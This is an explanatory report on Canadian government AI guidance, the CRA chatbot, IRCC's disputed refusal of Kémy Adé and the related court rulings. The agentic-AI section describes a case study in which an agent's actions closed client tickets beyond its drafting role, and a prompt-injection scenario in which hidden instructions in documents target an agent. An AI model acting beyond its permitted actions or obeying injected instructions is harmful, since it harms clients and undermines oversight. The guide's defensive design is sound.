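In February 2026 the government published design guidance for AI tools on Canada.ca. In a blog post about that guidance, it writes that all such tools "must align" with the Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence. This is stronger than the wording in the guide, where institutions only "should" align with the FASTER principles.

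In practice, this likely means that whoever reviews a new tool for Canada.ca can ask how the team has applied the guide. It does not make the guide a directive, since the design guidance is itself guidance. The design guidance also turns some of the guide's general advice into things a reviewer can see on the screen. For example, TBS says people should know when they are talking to a machine, and the Government of Canada's *Reference checklist for AI help applications* tells teams not to give the tool a human name, not to put "chat" or "chatbot" in its name, and to make links to sources highly visible.

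The two documents are not always consistent. TBS suggests varying the gender of virtual assistants to reflect the population, which makes less sense if they are not allowed to have human names. The Canada Revenue Agency follows the design guidance only in part, probably because it launched its chatbot a year before the guidance appeared. Its chat page no longer uses the name Charlie, but it still describes the assistant as a "GenAI chatbot" and opens it from an icon in the corner of the screen, although the blog post advises against floating icons.

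The blog post also warns against judging a tool by how many people use it. It recommends measuring how many users say the tool solved their problem and how accurate experts find its answers. In its report on the 2026 tax season, the agency gives only the number of chats and questions. The Government of Canada plans to launch AI Answers in the 2026–27 fiscal year and expects most departments to use it, so the agency may eventually have to explain why it needs its own chatbot.

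### Who answers for a system, and what the public can see

The *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, which TBS added in January 2026, leaves the binding duties to the Directive on Service and Digital. That directive makes a department's chief information officer responsible, with other officials, for managing the department's information and data. A taxpayer cannot tell from this who is responsible for a wrong answer about a tax credit. According to the union minutes, the head of the agency's digital services directorate presented the chatbot, but the public chat page does not name an official.

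In November 2025 the government published an AI Register covering more than 400 systems in 42 institutions, which makes it easier for the public to find out which systems exist. Unions had asked for a register, and before it was published Redden had to assemble a list from parliamentary documents, access-to-information requests and news reports. The Canada Revenue Agency alone uses 19 AI systems, including the chatbot, according to a spokesperson cited in *The CRA says it’s using AI* (Rana, 2026).

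Redden also complained to The Hill Times that people who know the government uses AI still "don't necessarily know how you've been impacted". A register cannot fully solve this problem, because a taxpayer can look up a system without learning whether it gave them bad advice.

### Why AI agents have their own guide

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it, but an AI agent can do harm directly, for example by sending messages or changing records. This is the main reason for the separate *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. It is undated, but its references include the guide on departmental responsibilities, so the current text cannot be older than January 2026.

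The Government of Canada explains the difference with four ways of scheduling a meeting:

| Level | What the software does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Suggests available times | Choosing a time and sending the invitations |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts the invitation | Approving it |
| 3. High autonomy | Schedules the meeting, logs its actions and notifies the user | Giving the instruction and the permissions |
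| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes and proposes or makes new bookings within set limits | Setting the limits and handling exceptions |

The important step is from level 2 to level 3, where the software starts to act without someone approving each action. The levels are only illustrative, and the guide does not set controls for each one, so a department still has to work out how much supervision its own agent needs.

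The first of the two added principles, bounded autonomy, means limiting in advance what data an agent can reach, which tools it can use and what it can do. Departments should give the agent read-only access by default and let it send or change things only for the step that needs it. A person should confirm such actions unless the likely effect is small and the action is trivial to reverse. Departments also have to plan for approval fatigue, since someone who approves hundreds of routine actions may stop reading them.

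Under the second principle, recoverability, departments should plan for something to go wrong anyway. Employees should be able to pause or stop the agent and return its work to a safe state. The off switch must be outside the agent, and the agent must not be able to change the log of its actions. If an action cannot be undone, the department should provide for previews and human approval, and ask its lawyers whether an agent is suitable for the task. Every agent also needs a named human owner. When that person leaves, the department should pause the agent, shut it down or formally hand it to someone else.

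One of the guide's case studies shows why a department needs both principles. An agent drafts replies to clients and routes their cases, and its designers intended it only to draft. During a surge in requests, tickets start to close after it drafts replies, because the ticketing system automatically marks a case as resolved after some reply and routing actions. Some clients get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

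In the better version, the team gives the agent a short list of permitted actions and no power to send replies or change a ticket's status. If the agent triggers a closure, it pauses automatically and alerts the team, and employees reopen the tickets with a step they have already tested. An agent with no power to change a ticket's status should not be able to close one, so the closure is probably a side effect in the ticketing system. A list of permitted actions is therefore not enough unless the team also checks how other software responds to those actions, and recoverability covers the cases they miss.

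A second case study covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document, hoping the agent will obey them. The recommended agent treats everything it reads as untrusted, has read-only access and cannot share information outside the department by default. The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot still mostly answers questions, but it already assigns users to employees, a modest form of routing. If the agency ever lets it change tax accounts, the guide for agents will matter much more.

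### Unions and jobs

The unions accept that AI is coming but object to its use as a substitute for staff. Sean O'Reilly, president of the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, told The Hill Times in 2025 that AI should improve public servants' work, not replace them. He was concerned that departments would use it to replace people while the finance minister was asking them to cut their budgets by 15 per cent over three years. Nathan Prier of the Canadian Association of Professional Employees wanted the government to hire more translators and consult them about the tools they need.

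Consultation can cause disputes even where a committee exists for it. At the February 2025 meeting, the Union of Taxation Employees complained that managers had refused to add an agenda item on software that records employees' work time. The managers said the request had come too late and that the matter was local.

The government says AI will take over simple work and leave people the harder cases. The agency says the chatbot is not meant to replace its contact centre staff, and managers promised the union to address "job security" as they introduced it. But the agency also says in its briefing notes that chats "eliminate phone calls that might have otherwise occurred". If that is true, the agency will eventually need fewer people to answer the phone, unless demand grows or staff use the time to answer more callers.

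So far the staffing figures do not show that the chatbot has led to job losses. The number of contact centre staff fell from 7,782 in 2022–23 to 4,547 in 2024–25, but almost all of that drop came before the generative version launched. In the fall of 2025, with the chatbot already in use, the agency was answering too few calls, so it extended the contracts of 850 employees and planned to rehire about 400 more.

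The Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, François Boileau, has since urged the agency to make better use of chatbots, but he insists that people continue to decide individual tax cases. In The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026), Boileau called AI "the way of the future", regardless of his own feelings about it.

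## A permanent residence refusal that disclosed the use of generative AI

In late February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused Kémy Adé's application for permanent residence, saying that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. Adé, a health scientist from France with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was working at McMaster University as a postdoctoral fellow and guest teacher. According to the refusal letter, her duties were wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. The Canadian lawyer Powell (2026) explained in *When AI gets it wrong* that Adé had never done any of this work or claimed to.

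The case became news because of a disclaimer at the bottom of the letter. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) disclosed there that generative AI had supported the processing of the application, and said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Toronto Star broke the story on 24 March and believed this was the first time IRCC had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal, according to haroldbasset's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post on the technology site Slashdot.

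Adé's lawyer asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened her file. The published accounts end there, without a second decision.

### What caused the error

The applicant's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, blamed the software. "Somehow, it hallucinated my client's job description," he said (Peoples Gazette, *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application*, 2026). Models do invent plausible details, so he may be right. But he also said he would love to see what the officer saw, which suggests he was inferring the cause from the refusal letter.

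Nobody has publicly established that AI invented the duties, and other explanations are possible. The immigration website Moving2Canada noted that the occupation code IRCC cited was completely different from the one Adé had used. Each code in Canada's occupational classification comes with a list of typical duties, so a single wrong code, entered by a person or a machine, could have brought in a technician's work. An officer could also have confused two applicants' files. Determining the cause would require the generated text, the documents the tool worked from and the officer's notes, none of which are included in IRCC's reported replies.

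Whichever explanation is correct, the officer's check failed. Anyone who compared the letter with the application should have noticed that the applicant was an immunologist and did not build robot panels.

### What the directive requires

The guide offers little to someone in Adé's position, but the binding Directive on Automated Decision-Making includes duties towards the people a decision affects. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions and covers systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, as well as older systems they have significantly changed since then. These institutions include IRCC but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which is excluded because of the statute that governs it. The directive would therefore not automatically bind the agency even if its chatbot began to decide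 tax cases.

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts to design a system, repeat it before launch and publish the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for risk reduction takes 15 per cent off its risk score.

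A system with 98 risk points scores 58 per cent, which puts it at level III, but this discount lowers its score to 49 per cent and its level to II. In the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a person had to make the final decision at levels III and IV, but a system could decide alone at levels I and II.

Departments answer the questions themselves, and TBS tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that cannot answer a question about risk therefore gets a lower score. The rule is awkward for generative AI because a department may know very little about a supplier's model.

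Departments may also underestimate the harm. University of Toronto researchers compared IRCC's assessment of its visa triage system with thousands of Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that delays had disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, but IRCC had rated such effects as at most moderate and reversible.

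The impact level determines many of the other duties. Under the 2023 text, departments had to tell clients in plain language, before any decision at level II or above, that an automated system would make the decision in whole or in part. If the directive covered Adé's application, a disclaimer in the refusal letter was too late, unless IRCC had also told her earlier. At the higher levels, departments had to give people a meaningful explanation with any refusal.

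The directive's quality assurance rules required departments to test a system for bias before launch, monitor its results, and check that its data were relevant, accurate and up to date. Higher-impact systems also needed a review by one or two qualified experts. Departments had to publish information on each system's effectiveness and efficiency. They also had to provide clients with the existing options for challenging a decision, but the directive did not create a new appeal.

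TBS amended the directive in June 2025, after its fourth review, but kept its basic design. TBS's October 2025 instructions for the assessment still list legal advice, testing, monitoring and recourse as duties at every impact level, and still tie peer review and human involvement to the level of impact. Departments now have to approve their published assessments on a schedule, whereas the 2023 text mentioned only reviewing and updating them. The directive also now has two provisions on reporting instead of one, and TBS has replaced the questionnaire.

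### Whether the directive covered Adé's refusal

In the guide, TBS writes that the directive applies when generative AI makes or informs an administrative decision, for example by summarizing a client's data. It does not apply to research, brainstorming, planning or routine correspondence. The Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope states more explicitly that the directive covers any summary a system generates and presents to an officer during the decision-making process, even if the officer makes the final decision. It also covers a pilot or beta test if the output contributes to decisions about real clients.

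IRCC's disclaimer covers only whether AI made or recommended the refusal. The directive would still apply if AI informed the refusal without doing either. The letter suggests that this happened, since IRCC disclosed that AI had supported the processing of the application and had produced content that an officer needed to verify. If that content was a summary of Adé's work history, and the officer read it before deciding, the directive applied.

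The best case for Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) rests on its own rules. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a note for the minister dated 12 February, rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". If the officer obeyed that rule, the tool had no part in the decision. It might have drafted the letter afterwards, or done clerical work outside the directive's scope, such as checking that the form was complete. According to Peoples Gazette, IRCC responded that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making process.

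This defence has some weak points. A letter telling an applicant why the government refused her is hardly routine correspondence. If the tool put the wrong duties into a letter after the officer had decided, the officer signed reasons that were not the real ones. IRCC also writes in the same note that it uses generative AI "for creating summaries", without explaining what it summarizes. Summarizing policy documents would be consistent with the ban, but summarizing applications for the officers who decide them would not. In haroldbasset's version of IRCC's reply, generative AI was not involved in the *final* decision, which does not rule out its use in earlier steps that the directive also covers.

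IRCC published its first AI strategy in the same month as the refusal. Immigration News Canada's *New Canada Immigration AI Strategy 2026 Sparks Fears* (2026) reported that some applicants feared refusals without human review, while others hoped for shorter backlogs. According to Powell, IRCC commits in the strategy to human oversight, transparency and fairness, and states that officers make all refusals based on their own review. The dispute over Adé's refusal is about what the officer had read rather than who made the decision.

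The official texts support the wider reading of the directive better than the narrower one. The open question is whether the officer saw the generated content before deciding, and IRCC is best placed to answer it.

Adé would also have trouble finding out whether IRCC had assessed the tool. IRCC says it conducts an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for every automated system that supports officers' decisions, and publishes more of them than any other department or agency. But the press accounts of her letter do not name the tool, and she cannot match it to an assessment without a name. It may have been IRCC Assistant (Beta), an internal chatbot for writing, summarization and analysis that the department launched in early 2026. The timing fits, but there is no public evidence that the officer used it. IRCC calls the chatbot a productivity tool, but the directive would still apply if officers used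 it to summarize applications they were deciding.

### Why TBS doubts that generative AI suits these decisions

TBS would still have some doubts after the assessment was completed. Departments often have to give reasons when they refuse someone, and it is difficult to trace how a large model produced a particular sentence. TBS tells anyone considering such a use to make sure they can find the data the tool relied on. Adé's officer would have had to look for the page of her application that mentioned control circuits, and leave the sentence out of the letter if there was no such page.

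TBS also warns that similar prompts can produce different outputs, which could lead to unequal treatment. Commenting on the Adé case, Toronto immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie said that the same prompt could produce a refusal letter or an acceptance. IRCC denies using a tool that writes the outcome, but summaries could have much the same effect if they mention a qualification for one applicant and leave out the same qualification for another.

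Suppliers might prohibit these uses. TBS writes that OpenAI forbids the use of its models for decisions about migration and asylum, and that Google prohibits "automated decisions" in areas that affect people's rights or well-being. Suppliers can revise their terms, so a department should check its own contract before relying on the guide's account of them. An officer might still be able to read an AI summary under a ban on automated decisions, but probably not under a ban on any use for migration decisions. IRCC describes its assistant as "ChatGPT-like" but does not name the model, so an outsider cannot tell which terms apply.

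### An AI summary as personal information

An AI summary of an immigration application, like the analyst's summary of the complaint letter, could be new personal information, which the department would have to verify and protect. TBS treats a risk level that a tool assigns to an applicant the same way.

In its note, IRCC says its AI tools "do not collect new personal information" and use only what the department already has. That may be true, but a generative tool can also create new information. If the tool wrote that Adé builds robot panels, it added a false statement about an identifiable person to the government's records. Unless someone corrects or removes it, the officer reconsidering her application could read it, as could an officer handling a later one.

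### How far an officer's check protects applicants

IRCC relies heavily on the fact that a person makes every refusal, but automation bias, or too much trust in the machine, makes this safeguard weaker than it seems. Suppose the tool's summary says that an applicant claims to be a scientist but assembles circuits. She could have exaggerated her experience, or the summary could be wrong. An officer who trusts the tool will tend to assume she exaggerated, and if the summary is wrong, its mistake becomes the reason for refusing her. TBS advises forming a view before consulting the tool, which here would mean reading the application before the summary.

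Time pressure makes this harder. Ziaie told New Canadian Media that internal IRCC figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary resident application. That figure does not cover permanent residence applications, which may take longer to review. Another immigration lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive about a refusal whose reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The matching timestamps raise doubts about whether anyone reviewed the file properly, but they do not prove that nobody did.

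Some of IRCC's older tools have protections that would not work for summaries. Its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool looks for patterns of fraud to identify applications that may need more verification. IRCC does not share the tool's output directly with the officers who decide those applications, partly to guard against officers refusing people simply because software flagged them. IRCC's triage models can approve the eligibility part of simple applications but cannot refuse anyone. A summary is useful only if the officer reads it, and a mistake in it can hurt an applicant as easily as help one.

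Since 26 May 2026, three months after Adé's refusal, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has sent the officer's decision notes with most permanent residence refusals, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). The notes should help applicants spot factual errors, although Adé could already see hers in the refusal letter. IRCC does not promise to include any AI-generated text that the officer read, and it may remove parts of the notes to protect sensitive information.

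### What the Federal Court has decided

An applicant who cannot persuade IRCC to reconsider can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. The leading case on software is *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023 FC 464). The applicant argued that IRCC had used AI in refusing him a work permit. He pointed to Chinook, a program that displays applicants' information to officers in a more convenient form. Justice Brown rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision, as Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. He asked whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether AI was used. Courts have continued to uphold software-assisted processing where an officer remains responsible for the result, according to an analysis in Law360 Canada.

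*Haghshenas* would not necessarily protect a refusal like Adé's. IRCC maintains that Chinook does not use AI and only presents information about the client, whereas a generative tool can add facts that nobody submitted. The court's test could also help an applicant, because a refusal that depends on job duties found nowhere in the application is hard to defend as reasonable, even if the applicant cannot prove where the duties came from.

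*Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, supports this view. Justice Angus Grant sent back a decision by the Immigration and Refugee Board to strip a man of his refugee status. Among other errors, the board had quoted a Federal Court ruling that does not exist on the pivotal question of whether harassment was a serious crime. Grant found it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about, but he did not need to know that to find that the quotation undermined the decision.

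AI did not come up in that case, according to *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026). The man's own lawyer thought the cause was carelessness, and the board tells its members not to use AI in their decisions. People can evidently invent authorities without using AI, which is another reason for caution about what happened in Adé's file.

The court has not settled whether an officer who relies on a false AI-generated summary has exercised independent judgment, whether IRCC must hand over the summary and the prompt behind it, or whether a breach of the directive, such as a missing assessment, would be enough to overturn an otherwise reasonable refusal. The reasoning in *Haghshenas* suggests that such a breach might not be enough, because Brown focused on the decision and not on the technology.

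Applicants have had to rely partly on litigation to learn about IRCC's software. In the earlier case *Ocran*, a woman challenging IRCC's refusal of her study permit argued that its reasons were contradictory and even inhuman. In 2021 IRCC told Will Tao, a lawyer with a client in a similar position, that it planned to file an affidavit in *Ocran*, as Mach (2026) recounts in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*. In February 2026, immigration lawyers including Tao and Ziaie launched an organization to monitor the department's tools.

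IRCC advises people who challenge a refusal in court to state that they have not received the reasons for it, even if they have the officer's notes. The court can then request the complete reasons and check whether IRCC removed anything from the notes. A judge could reasonably ask whether the complete reasons include an AI summary, but Adé's case may never reach a judge because her file has been reopened.
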